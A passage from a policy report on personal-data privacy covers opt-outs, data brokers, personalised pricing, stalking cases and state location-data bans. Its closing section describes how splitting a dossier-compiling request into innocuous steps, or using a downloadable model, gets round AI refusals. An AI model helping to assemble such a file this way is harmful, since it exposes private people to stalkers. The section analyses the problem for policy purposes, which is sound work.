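But a buyer who loses one source may not find another as good. There is evidence that blocking the advertising ID hindered criminals who misuse personal data, which it would not have done if substitutes were easy to get. Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, compared American zip codes with many iPhones to zip codes with few, since Apple's tracking prompt did not affect Android phones. After the prompt was introduced, a zip code whose iPhone share was ten percentage points higher had 6.1% fewer complaints to the federal consumer finance regulator. Complaints fell mainly for frauds that need personal data, such as identity theft, and changed little for mortgages and student loans. Prices for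 financial data and phone data rose on the dark web, the hidden part of the internet where criminals trade, as one would expect if sellers had less data to offer.

The estimate looks large, given that fraudsters had plenty of other sources of data. Taken literally, it means that a zip code where half the phones were iPhones had over a quarter fewer complaints than one with no iPhones. The researchers estimate a more modest saving of $274 million a year, or about 2% of the fraud losses Americans reported in 2024. Places with many iPhones differ from other places in ways that could affect fraud, though complaints in both followed similar trends before the prompt.

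The study also cannot show whether a person who refused tracking was safer herself, only that her zip code was. She probably was, because a thief needs her own details to open an account in her name.

### Guessing what people withdrew

In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2022) studied a company that works for many of the largest travel websites. The company puts a cookie, a small identifying file, in each visitor's browser, predicts whether the visitor will buy from the site, and shows competitors' ads to those who probably won't. The researchers compared five EU countries with the United States, Canada and Russia from April to July 2018.

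After the GDPR took effect, the company saw about 12.5% fewer cookies in the EU than it otherwise would have. The remaining cookies were easier to follow. The share that the company saw again four weeks later rose by about 8%, from 6.0% to 6.5%.

One reason is that refusing consent replaced deleting cookies, a cruder way of hiding. Suppose four travellers each visit a site twice, and one of them deletes her cookies between visits. The company counts five visitors and sees three of them return. If she refuses consent instead, it counts three visitors and sees all of them return. She is better hidden, but she no longer distorts the company's data about everyone else. Another reason may be that people who rarely use a site are the most likely to refuse. The researchers found some evidence of both.

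Advertisers gradually raised their bids for the people who stayed, by about 12% on average, which made up for some of the lost clicks. The company's predictions about people who had consented got no worse. Although the company lost little, opting out still worked for those who refused, because the company made no predictions about them and showed them no ads. The travel websites could still see what these people did on their sites.

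The study covers one industry for a few months, and many websites had not yet complied with the law. The 12.5% also refers to cookies, not people. Someone who deletes her cookies appears several times, so the share of visitors who refused may have been smaller.

Apple's prompt is a better test of inference, because advertisers still wanted to reach the people who had refused. Meta had used the advertising ID to learn whether people who clicked on an ad then bought the product. Between 80% and 85% of the users who saw the prompt refused, and Meta replaced their missing purchase data with statistical estimates.

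*Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) compared Meta campaigns that aimed for purchases with campaigns by the same advertisers that aimed only for clicks. The share of viewers who clicked fell by 37% in the purchase campaigns relative to the click campaigns, so Meta's estimates fell well short of replacing the data. Online shops that relied heavily on Meta also lost revenue compared with those that relied on it less. The 2024 draft put the loss at 39%, and the version that Management Science accepted (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) gave a range of 8–40%, depending on the method.

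Those losses came from mass refusal, which removed most of the purchases Meta could have learned from. If Nora alone had refused, Meta would have had nearly everyone else's purchases to estimate hers from. The study also ends in 2022, when models were much weaker.

Withdrawing the record of a visit to a neurology clinic protects Nora more than withdrawing data about her ordinary tastes, which advertising mostly depends on and which are much easier to guess. Her own writing can undo that protection, since an agent might connect her posts about migraine to her name without using any broker's data.

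### Other people keep sharing

Nora's request won't persuade anyone else to opt out, and the travel study suggests that it may make the people who stay slightly easier to track. If she acts alone, the sceptic's objection is hard to answer.

The best reply is that people's choices often change together. About 1.5% of Californians have signed up for DROP, while at least 80% of iPhone users who saw Apple's prompt refused tracking. Many people who would never look for a privacy tool will say no when asked. But Apple changed those millions of choices by deciding to ask, and no single user could have done that.

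Mass refusal also tends to move some business to the largest companies, which an opt-out from data sharing affects least. After Apple's prompt, advertisers moved about five percentage points of their spending to Google, which depended less on tracking people through other companies' apps. Aridor, Che and Salz have the same worry about the GDPR, because a company with many services of its own can learn a lot about its users without data from others.

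### Worse offers for people who hide

*Personalization and Privacy Choice* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2025) explains how hiding their data can cost people money. In the model, each shop sets a list price that anyone can pay. People who hide their data pay that price. A shop knows what its product is worth to people who share their data, and can offer them discounts.

Suppose two shops sell running shoes that cost them $20 a pair. The first shop's shoes are worth $90 to Nora and its rival's are worth $60, and both shops know this. The rival would cut its price to as low as $20 to win her, leaving her with a gain of $40. To keep her, the first shop must offer her at least that gain, so it can charge her no more than $50. If its list price is $70, Nora saves $20 by sharing her data.

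The list price also limits what the shop can charge people who share. It would like to charge $90 to a customer who values its shoes at $90 and has no use for the rival's, but she can always pay the list price of $70. The shop therefore has a reason to raise its list price when more people share. A higher list price loses it some sales to people who hide, but this matters less when few people hide, so Nora ends up paying more because other people share.

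Rhodes and Zhou consider two shops with no production costs, whose customers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the privacy preferences they assume, 91.2% of people share their data. Consumers as a group would be best off if only 46.5% did, with a total gain of about 9%. The prices and gains below come from Rhodes and Zhou's formulas and leave out any dislike of sharing.

| Share of people who share | List price | Average gain for someone who hides | Average gain for someone who shares |
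|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 46.5% | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 91.2% | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

When 91.2% share, hiding costs the average person 0.26, so only people who dislike sharing more than that will hide.

In the same model, one person cannot change the outcome. Suppose everyone dislikes sharing by the same amount, 0.20. If nobody shares, each person gains 0.28. Anyone who started sharing would gain only 0.20, so nobody starts. If everybody shares, each person gains 0.13, about half as much. But anyone who hid would face a list price so high that she would buy nothing, so nobody hides.

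The model also gives some support to opt-outs. With only one shop, a customer does not get a worse deal by hiding her data. If she values the product above the list price, she pays that price whether or not she shares. If she values it at less, she gains nothing either way, because if she shared, the shop would charge her exactly what the product is worth to her. All Nora loses by hiding is the benefit of having shops compete for her.

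A right to hide can also help people who never use it. If nobody could hide, the average customer in the two-shop example would gain 0.333. When 8.8% hide, those who share gain 0.342, because the shops have to keep their list prices down for those who hide. Rhodes and Zhou prove that in markets like this a free right to hide benefits every consumer, as long as some people use it.

In other markets, more sharing lowers prices. Suppose a platform recommends to each customer the product worth most to them after subtracting its price. Customers who share their data see the best offer at once, so shops have to compete harder. In one example, the price is 0.41 if everyone shares and 0.48 if nobody does. If people slightly dislike sharing and are given a new right to hide their data, they all use it and all end up worse off.

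Rhodes and Zhou assume that shops know nothing about the tastes of people who hide. This conflicts with the sceptic's claim that companies can learn or infer the same facts anyway. If shops can work out Nora's tastes without her data, they can offer her the same discounts as people who share, so she loses little by hiding. If they can't, her opt-out has kept information from them. The sceptic may be right that shops know a fact about her anyway, or that she will lose out because they don't, but not both.

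The law also affects what people give up by keeping their data private. Aridor, Che and Salz note that the GDPR forbids companies from discriminating against people who refuse consent, while California lets companies offer explicit incentives to share.

### What sellers do now

There is much less evidence on whether shops set prices this way. The FTC's staff found that the six companies had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops and online casinos. Their tools ranged from setting prices for a group of stores to choosing offers for one person. In one of the staff's examples, a pharmacy leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they would buy the product anyway, so the customers it knows best get the worse offer. Rhodes and Zhou predict the opposite.

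That example is hypothetical, as is one in the FTC's announcement, in which a shop shows a new parent more expensive baby thermometers. Several companies told the staff that their tools increase revenue by 2–5%, but that claim is partly marketing, and a company can also raise revenue by selling more at lower prices. Some objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices. The staff had not yet established how the tools affected prices. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented from publishing so early and accused his colleagues of rushing to meet a "nakedly political deadline".

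The best-known field test concerns Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. Groundwork Collaborative, a campaign group, ran it with two partners for *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). In September 2025, 437 volunteers filled identical baskets at the same time, using five shops in four cities, and 193 of their submissions were complete enough to analyse. Instacart showed 74% of the items at more than one price, with an average gap of 13% between the lowest and highest. At a Target in Ohio, the same basket cost between $84.43 and $90.47.

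These results show that people paid different prices, but not that Instacart chose the prices according to what it knew about them. The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart explained the differences, and found no meaningful effect. They had shopping histories only for the two Target shops, and Instacart may have information about its customers that a survey wouldn't collect. Personalised pricing therefore remains possible, but random price tests would produce the same pattern.

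Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the price differences could cost a family about $1,200 a year. That would be true only if the same family kept getting the higher prices. If Instacart assigned prices at random each time, the differences would mostly average out.

Instacart replied that its prices never change in real time and that ten retailers ran tests in its app, according to CBS (2025). It ended the tests that December, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company acknowledged shoppers' concerns. Its chief executive had told investors in 2024 that the technology helped find out which products customers were more price-sensitive about. A shop can use what it learns this way to set one price for everybody. Nora would then pay a price based on other shoppers' behaviour, whether or not she opted out.

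Researchers could adapt this test to find out whether an opt-out affects prices. Half the volunteers would shop with their usual accounts and half with new accounts that had no history, all at the same time. If the two groups paid the same on average, personal history would not be raising or lowering prices overall. They would also need to compare how widely prices varied within each group, to detect discounts for some people and higher prices for others.

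### When one address matters

In June 2025 a gunman went to the homes of two Minnesota legislators. He killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state's House of Representatives, and her husband, and wounded Senator John Hoffman and his wife. Investigators found notebooks that named dozens of officials and listed people-search websites.

*Brokered Abuse* (2024) describes earlier attacks by people who had bought the victim's address from a data broker. A stalker paid less than $2 in 2013 for the home address of Timothy Corrigan, a federal judge in Florida, and later fired at his house, missing his head by 1.6 inches. Liam Youens paid a broker $45 for Amy Boyer's Social Security number, $30 for her home address and $109 for her work address, then shot her dead at work.

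Most of the sceptic's argument fails for a home address. Other people's data won't show which house is Nora's, and she loses no discount by removing her address. The remaining problem, that her address is available from other sources, is serious because it is on a public deed. DROP does not cover public records, so a people-search site may be able to keep showing an address it took from the deed.

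Laws that protect judges try to close this gap. In July 2020 a lawyer went to the New Jersey home of Esther Salas, a federal judge, killed her son Daniel Anderl and wounded her husband. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law that year, and Congress passed a similar law for federal judges in 2022. The federal law bars data brokers from selling judges' home addresses, and lets judges require websites to take them down. New Jersey's law covers judges, prosecutors and police officers, who can also have their addresses removed from public property records.

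A person at risk needs restrictions on both public records and brokers. *Brokered Abuse* points out that brokers can also buy addresses from other companies, and an agent may be able to find the deed without using a broker. But these laws protect only a few occupations, such as judges. Most people whose former partners are looking for them are not judges, and Hortman and Hoffman were not either.

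California has a separate programme for victims of abuse, called Safe at Home. If a member tells a broker that she fears for her safety, the broker must keep her home address and phone number off the internet for four years. But she has to write to each broker separately, and again as brokers collect new data. *Brokered Abuse* argues that this repeated work can itself distress someone who is trying to recover.

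The protection a hidden address gives depends on the attacker. Youens spent $184 to find one woman, Boyer, so a somewhat higher price would probably not have stopped him, and hiding only her home address would not have protected her at work. A gunman with a list of dozens of names has to repeat the search for each one, so an extra hour per person would hinder him more. Agents can do much of that work cheaply, which makes it more important to remove the address from every page they can read.

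Hiding addresses also has drawbacks. Reporters sometimes need an address to check whether a legislator lives in the district she represents. Dangerous people can opt out too, and *Brokered Abuse* notes that someone may avoid harm by learning from a broker about an acquaintance's restraining order or criminal record. A law that covers only addresses and phone numbers would leave court records available.

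### Which harms an opt-out reduces

An opt-out helps Nora most when someone needs a particular record about her to harm her and few others hold that record. It helps least when other people's data would work just as well. Even a small benefit can justify the ten minutes that DROP takes, since signing up does not cause most of the harms it cannot prevent.

| Harm to Nora | Does her own opt-out reduce it? | Why |
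|---|---|---|
| A stranger buys her home address | Yes, if public records don't show it | Strangers' data cannot supply it |
| A thief uses her details to open an account | Probably | Fewer companies hold copies that could leak |
| A buyer learns from an app that she visited a clinic | Yes, if she refuses before the app's data is sold | Few others hold the record, and it is hard to guess |
| The supermarket uses her purchases to choose her offers | Only if the supermarket itself agrees to stop | DROP does not cover shops' own customer data |
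| An employer guesses her income or family plans | Very little | Other people's data reveals the pattern |
| Someone connects her forum posts to her name | No | The clues are in the public posts |
| Someone traces her through a relative's DNA | No | The relative supplied the data |
| Shops raise list prices because others share | No | One person's choice does not affect the price |

In car insurance, whether opting out helps depends on how the person drives. If Nora stops her carmaker from selling her driving data, an insurer cannot use it to raise her premium, which protects her if she brakes hard. But if most drivers share their data and the careful ones get discounts, she will pay the standard rate even if she drives well enough to earn a discount.

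## Limits that do not depend on individual choice

Nora Ellis cannot opt out for her neighbours, or for the strangers whose records let a company guess things about her. A rule that covers everyone can limit what companies do with those records, and it protects her even if she has never heard of it. Such a rule can apply when a company collects or sells a record, or when somebody uses one to make a decision about her. Economists have also suggested taxing the trade in personal data, or putting a trusted intermediary between people and buyers.

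### Orders against individual brokers

The FTC sued Kochava, an Idaho data broker, in August 2022 for selling the movements of hundreds of millions of phones, including visits to clinics and places of worship. The agency relied on its general power to stop unfair business practices. According to Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026), a judge dismissed the first complaint in 2023 but let an amended one go ahead in February 2024. The judge accepted that an invasion of privacy can itself be an injury, so the FTC did not have to prove that a buyer had used Kochava's data to stalk or blackmail anyone.

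The two sides agreed to a settlement in May 2026 that becomes binding once the judge signs it. Kochava and its subsidiary may not sell or share records of visits to sensitive places unless the person has agreed and the data is used to provide something she directly requested. They must also check that their suppliers obtained consent. An opt-out system, by contrast, lets a broker sell the record of Nora's visit to the neurology clinic until she objects. The order would bar Kochava from selling that record to an advertiser at all, because she never asked the advertiser for anything.

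The order's weakness is that it protects only visits to places on a list. Notice & Comment's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, by three former federal officials, compares it with the FTC's 2024 order against another broker, X-Mode Social. The X-Mode list also covered union offices, prisons and associations that serve particular ethnic groups, and that order also barred X-Mode from using the data itself. Kochava may still analyse the visits, for example to decide which ads a person sees. The article also points out that a stalker can learn a woman's routine from a week of visits to a coffee shop, which is on neither list.

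Settlements also bind one company at a time. This one took almost four years, and there are hundreds of other brokers.

### State bans on selling precise location

State legislatures can regulate a whole industry at once. Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia have recently restricted the trade in location data (Alajaji, *Privacy on the Map (Part 2)*, 2026). Maryland was the first to ban sales of precise location data, and Oregon's ban followed in January 2026. Virginia's ban passed with no votes against it and took effect in July (The Record, *Virginia enacts ban on precise geolocation data*). In June the Massachusetts House approved a similar ban by 146 votes to 0 (WBUR, *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill*, 2026).

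In California, by contrast, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in September that would have restricted sales of location, biometric and other sensitive data, calling its "categorical ban" "a step too far" (Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*). Advertising groups had urged him to veto it. Nora lives in the state with the easiest deletion request in the country, but a broker may still sell her location data unless she makes one.

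What a ban covers depends on its definitions. Virginia counts location data as precise if it places someone within a radius of 1,750 feet, and counts a transfer as a sale only if the buyer pays money. Maryland and Oregon define a sale more broadly, according to Regulatory Oversight. Mondaq's *From Opt-In to Ban* warns that Virginia's law may not cover less precise or grouped location data.

Coarser data can still identify people. A circle with a radius of 1,750 feet covers about a third of a square mile and holds roughly 1,700 people in a city with 5,000 per square mile. Nora is well hidden if a buyer knows only the circle where she sleeps. If the buyer also knows the circle where she works, and one in 500 of her neighbours works there, only three or four candidates remain. An agent that has read her forum posts about night shifts in a laboratory could probably pick her out. As models get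 better at this, the radius would have to be larger to hide people.

These bans are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. The closest evidence is the drop in fraud complaints after Apple introduced its tracking prompt, which also cut off data about millions of people at once. Researchers could compare fraud complaints and brokers' prices in Virginia with those in neighbouring states without a ban, before and after July 2026.

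### Foreign buyers and a withdrawn federal rule

Two federal measures restrict sales according to who is buying. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 forbids data brokers to sell Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. A Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, also applies to other American sellers and adds Cuba and Venezuela. It covers bulk data, which for precise location means data from more than 1,000 devices, even if the seller has removed the names. Most privacy laws treat nameless data more leniently, which makes them less suited than this rule to a market where deanonymisation is cheap.

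Both measures rely on sellers knowing who their customers are. Sherman et al. bought data on military personnel in 2023 through a ".asia" web address, and a foreign agency could use a front company with an American address. The Justice Department requires sellers to forbid other foreign customers from reselling the data to these countries, but a contract does little to stop a customer who is willing to lie. An agency could also use its own software agents to collect data from public pages without buying any.

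The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a wider rule in December 2024. It would have treated many data brokers as credit reporting agencies, whose customers need a legally recognised reason, such as a loan application, to buy a report on someone. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying such a rule was not necessary or appropriate at the time.

The proposal would have made sales depend on the buyer's purpose, which price does not do, whether high or low. A stalker would have had no recognised reason to buy Nora's address. But banks and fraud investigators buy the same addresses and Social Security numbers to verify applicants' identities, and a short list of permitted purposes could have blocked some of those purchases.

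### Limits on collection and use

Maryland also limits what data companies may collect. Its law took effect in October 2025 and has applied to their handling of data since April 2026. Companies may collect only the personal data reasonably necessary for a product or service the customer requested, and sensitive data only if strictly necessary. A weather app needs to know which town Nora is in, but it probably does not need to record her position all day and night.

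Limits on collection hold up better than limits on sale as compilation costs fall, because a record that nobody collects cannot leak, and no agent can add it to a file. Maryland's law covers companies that handle data on at least 35,000 of the state's consumers, or on 10,000 if they earn more than 20% of their revenue from selling data, according to Broadband Breakfast's *States Ramp Up Restrictions on Sale of Sensitive Consumer Data*. An app that relies on data sales for its revenue is therefore covered while it is still fairly small.

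Companies will argue about which data are necessary. A weather app could offer street-by-street storm alerts and say it needs users' exact locations for them. These limits also hinder research, because some of the most useful studies rely on data that companies collected for another reason, such as web searches used to track epidemics.

Limits on use apply after a company has the data. Bloomberg Law's *States Leapfrog California on Privacy Law* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Maryland have prohibited businesses from using consumers' personal data to set personalised prices, and that New York wants to do the same. A well-drafted limit on use could also cover inferences, wherever the underlying records came from. Some older laws already apply regardless of the source. If Nora's migraines are severe enough to count as a disability, an employer generally may not reject her because of them,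 whether he learned of them from a broker, an agent or a neighbour.

Proof is difficult because Nora would have to find out why she did not get the job. Even the Instacart test could not establish whether the company based its prices on what it knew about each shopper.

### When closing the market helps

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, closing a data market can raise total surplus. If only Ruth sells her data, for example, her sale lowers the total by 0.56. But a sale adds 0.25 when the seller minds exposure as little as Ruth does (v = 0.5) and the data reveals nothing about anybody else. With two such sellers for every pair like Ruth and Nora, closing the market still raises total surplus, but with three it lowers it. A regulator could use the theory to decide what to measure, but nobody seems to have made those measurements for a real market.

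*Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) models a seller with no competitors. Each purchase of its product creates a record that the seller can sell to another company. That company uses the record more intensively if it thinks the customer is willing to pay more, and she then loses more privacy. Income from records gives the seller a reason to cut its price and attract more customers, so a ban on selling records can make the product more expensive.

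One analysis compares three legal regimes. If sellers may freely sell customers' records, a seller cannot credibly promise to keep records private, so it sells them all. Under a ban, it sells none. If the law enforces sellers' promises, a seller can offer a private version of the product and a cheaper one that comes with permission to sell the customer's record.

The results depend on who loses most from the use of their data. When the seller starts selling records, it cuts the price just enough to keep the customer who was barely willing to buy. This cut is too small to compensate customers who value the product more if they also lose more from data use, but it more than compensates them if they lose less.

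The table applies the formulas of Dworczak and colleagues to an app whose value to people is spread evenly between $0 and $100. θ is a person's value for the app divided by $100. In the first example, a person loses 1.5θ per unit of data use, as when the data's buyer overcharges keen customers. In the second, the loss is 0.8(1 − θ), as when poorer customers value the app less and get worse credit because of the data. The gain and profit columns are averages over everyone, including people who don't buy the app.

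| Who loses most from data use | Regime | Price of the app | Share who buy | Consumers' gain | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who value the app highly | Free sale | $2 | 77% | $2 | $30 |
| | Ban | $50 | 50% | $13 | $25 |
| | Enforceable promises | $4, or $76 for the private version | 71% | $5 | $32 |
| People who value the app little | Free sale | $27 to $35 | 45% | $16 | $41 |
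| | Ban | $50 | 50% | $13 | $25 |
| | Enforceable promises | $25 to $31, or $50 for the private version | 50% | $17 | $42 |

The ban raises the price in both examples. In the first, consumers are still much better off on average, because most of them would lose far more in privacy with the $2 app than they would save. But about a quarter of the population would buy the app under free sale and cannot afford it under the ban. In the second example, the ban is worse for consumers than either alternative.

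Dworczak and colleagues prove that enforceable promises are never worse for everyone than free sale or a ban. This does not guarantee that consumers do better, because the result holds as long as the seller does no worse, and with promises the seller can always copy what it would have done under the other regimes. In the first example, promises give the seller the highest profit but give consumers less than half of what they would gain under a ban. For consumers alone, any of the three regimes can be best.

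They also provide a test that uses only prices. When people who value the product highly lose more from data use, promises are at least as good as a ban for everyone if the private version costs no more than the product would under a ban. In the table, the private version costs $76 and the product would cost $50 under a ban, so promises fail the test. A regulator could try this comparison for apps that also sell a private version, since some states have sale bans and others don't.

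The model assumes that someone who does not buy the product loses nothing. It therefore includes the benefit to customers of banning the sale of their own records, but not the benefit to Nora of banning the sale of Ruth's records. If customers' records also expose other people, the case for a ban is stronger than the model suggests.

### A veto over other people's records

Sun's model includes people who never dealt with the company that discloses the data. In the earlier example, a retailer's record about one customer leads an insurer to raise quotes for some similar people and lower them for others.

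Sun proposes letting each of these people veto the use of the record in setting their own price. Those who would pay more refuse, and those who would get a discount agree. In one example with two groups of equal size, disclosure reduces the sum of customer surplus and insurer profit by 0.16 for one group and increases it by 0.50 for the other. The total gain is 0.35 under free disclosure, 0 under a ban on using the record, and 0.50 under the veto.

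Sun's veto is a much stronger right than an opt-out. DROP lets Nora delete records about herself, while the veto would let her stop an insurer from using a record about Ruth to price Nora's policy. A flat ban on personalised pricing, like those in Connecticut and Maryland, protects people who would have paid more but also takes away discounts.

The proof assumes that each person can tell whether the record would raise or lower her price, which few people could do. It also assumes that the retailer discloses the record only to help its own sales and cannot sell it. When Sun lets the retailer sell its data, the retailer either discloses the same information as before or, once the buyer has enough other customers to price, reveals everything.

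Enforcing the veto would also be hard. The insurer profits from using the record even when doing so harms the person, so the law would have to compel it to comply. It may have trained its pricing model on millions of records, and it would have to quote Nora a price as if the ones she vetoed had not been included. That might require a second model trained without them, and an auditor who could tell whether they had affected her price.

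### Taxes on data

A tax can discourage harmful sales without forbidding useful ones, if the tax authority can tell them apart. In the example with Ruth and Nora, the platform gains 0.655 from buying Ruth's data after paying her, so a tax equal to Nora's loss of 1.215 would stop the purchase. People whose data reveals nothing about others would pay no tax and could keep selling.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that personalised taxes of this kind lead to the best possible outcome, but consider them impractical because the authority would have to know how closely each person resembles every other and how much each values privacy. It would in effect need a file on the whole population. A single rate for everyone avoids this, but it would have to exceed 0.655 to stop Ruth's sale, and that would also stop every harmless sale that makes the platform 0.25. A uniform tax is therefore sure to help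 only where closing the whole market would also help.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Intersectional Data and the Social Cost of Digital Extraction*, proposes taxing a record according to how much it reveals about protected traits such as race, gender and disability. The price of a record X would be

V(X) = c + λ × I(X; S)

Here c is the cost of producing the record, and S is the person's combination of protected traits. The mutual information I(X; S) measures how much X reduces uncertainty about S. Legislators would set the tax rate λ. Suppose half of a group has a certain disability. A record that shows for certain whether someone has it carries one bit of information. A record that moves the estimate from 50% to 75% for some people and 25% for the rest carries 0.19 bits. At $1 a bit, the tax would be $1 on the first record and 19 cents on the second.

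Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that companies could manipulate the measurements unless regulators have strong audit rights, and that dominant platforms might simply pay the tax and pass it on. Cheap compilation adds another problem, because records that are harmless separately can be revealing together. One record might show an unnamed phone's visits to a neurology clinic, and another might show that the phone is Nora's. Each alone would reveal almost nothing about her and carry almost no tax, but a buyer with both would know about her visits. The formula also measures only what a record reveals about its own subject, so it would not charge for what Ruth's purchases reveal about Nora.

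### Mediators, trusts and councils

Acemoglu and colleagues also propose a mediator that collects everybody's data and removes what it reveals about people who don't want to sell. In the two-person example, the mediator would subtract 0.9 times Nora's reading from Ruth's and pass on the remainder. This is uncorrelated with Nora's reading, so the platform learns nothing about her.

They state that the platform would still learn as much as before about the people who sell. That is true if everyone sells, but it cannot be true here. The two women's numbers share 81% of their variance, and data that reveals nothing about Nora cannot reveal that shared part of Ruth's number. With the proposed formula, the platform removes about 2% of its error about Ruth, compared with 50% if she sold her data directly. At a correlation of 0.3, it would still remove 41%. The method therefore works well for people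 who are only loosely alike, but when two people are very alike, it protects one by making the other's data almost worthless, and a platform would have little reason to take part.

Nora would also have to give the mediator her data to get this protection, because it cannot subtract a reading it doesn't have. Acemoglu and colleagues say the mediator must be completely trustworthy, but they do not try to solve the problem of ensuring that it is. 23andMe's customers also trusted the company with their DNA, and it later had a data breach and went bankrupt. A buyer could also undo the subtraction if it can compile Nora's data from another source.

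A data trust is an organisation that controls its members' data and has a legal duty to act in their interest, so it could refuse insurers, license data to medical researchers and bargain over terms. If too few people joined, it would face the same problem as individual refusal. To stop strangers from tracing people through their relatives, for example, a trust would have needed nearly all of 23andMe's customers to join. Kasy's citizens' councils avoid this problem only if their decisions bind people who did not take part, which would require powers that normally belong to a legislature. The promise by 23andMe's new owner to keep personal information from insurers shows that one decision can cover a whole group, although the customers did not vote on it.

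### Files that nobody sells

Suppose all of these rules were in force, and Nora's former husband asked an agent to find out where she lives now. He sells nothing, so neither a ban nor a tax on sales would affect him. The agent would read public pages, which do not count as data collected from her under Maryland's definition. The GDPR leaves a similar gap because it does not apply to what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes. The company that runs the agent would be giving him information about someone it has no relationship with, much as a broker does, but California's privacy law largely excludes public information.

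Someone who compiles a file on a private person and then stalks or threatens her breaks the law, though enforcement may come too late to help her. A legislature could instead make it illegal to compile the file without her permission. But biographers, reporters and tenants checking on a landlord also compile information about people without permission, and in the United States such a law would probably violate the First Amendment.

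*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) shows how courts might reason. Vermont had barred pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing, and barred drug companies from using them that way, but let researchers and others have them. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it singled out certain speakers and messages. The majority suggested that a law allowing disclosure in only a few narrow circumstances would have been easier to defend. This is a problem for rules based on purpose, because exceptions that protect research and fraud control could make a law look more like Vermont's.

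### Scraping limits and forum design

A legislature could restrict how programs collect personal data, instead of restricting the people who compile it. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to ask programs not to copy certain pages, but it has no legal force. In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog argue that copying personal data in bulk conflicts with nearly every principle of privacy law, including consent and limits on what data may be used for. They want the law to treat this copying as a form of surveillance, and to make websites responsible for guarding against it as part of their duty to keep data secure. They note that most lawsuits over scraping so far have been between companies, with nobody representing the people whose data was taken.

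Limits on copying hinder mass searches much more than searches for one person. Suppose the forum lets each account read 200 pages a day. Copying the posts of 89,000 members, the number in the Hacker News experiment, at ten pages per member would take 4,450 days with one account, or less than five with a thousand. Nora's former husband needs only her ten pages, and no website can distinguish him from an ordinary reader.

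Besides the harm to research and journalism, Solove and Hartzog worry that companies would lock down their sites to protect what they see as their property, dividing the web into walled gardens. Large platforms would keep their own copies of everything either way.

A forum can do more for Nora by changing what any reader can see. In the film-forum test, the people who had mentioned the most films were by far the easiest to match. If a forum stopped listing all of a member's posts on one page, or gave her a new nickname in each discussion, fewer of her posts would be linked together. But members with migraine could then no longer tell whose advice had been good before, and moderators would find it harder to spot a troublemaker. Hiding posts from search engines would also hide them from newly diagnosed people who are looking for help. None of these changes would remove posts from archives that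 have already copied them or from models already trained on them.

### Refusals by AI models

AI companies can train their models to refuse to compile files on private people. One company's refusals do little to protect people if a competitor's model will compile the file, as happened in Chen and colleagues' experiment, or if anyone can download a model that does it about as well.

The task is also hard for a model to recognise, because each step of the LinkedIn attack, such as summarising someone's posts, resembles a request that a recruiter or librarian might make. An attacker who sends the steps separately may never trigger a refusal.

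Refusals can still protect people from attackers who have only one target. Suppose it takes $50 worth of someone's time to set up a downloadable model that will not refuse. That raises the cost of a single file from $3 to $53, which might deter a nosy colleague, though probably not a determined stalker. For a company that compiles 10,000 files, it adds half a cent to each. Limits on copying slow down the company but hardly affect the colleague, so the two measures are more useful together.

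Refusals block people with good reasons to search. A bank may want to know whether a loan applicant exists, and a woman may want to check a man's history before meeting him. A model cannot verify either reason, and the former husband can give the same ones. AI companies could allow such searches only for customers who prove their identity and state a purpose, and keep a log that a regulator can inspect. This would resemble the withdrawn federal rule on brokers, and would suit banks better than freelance reporters or tenants, who may struggle to prove that they qualify. It would also depend on companies enforcing the checks, which the broker that let Sherman et al. skip one did not do.
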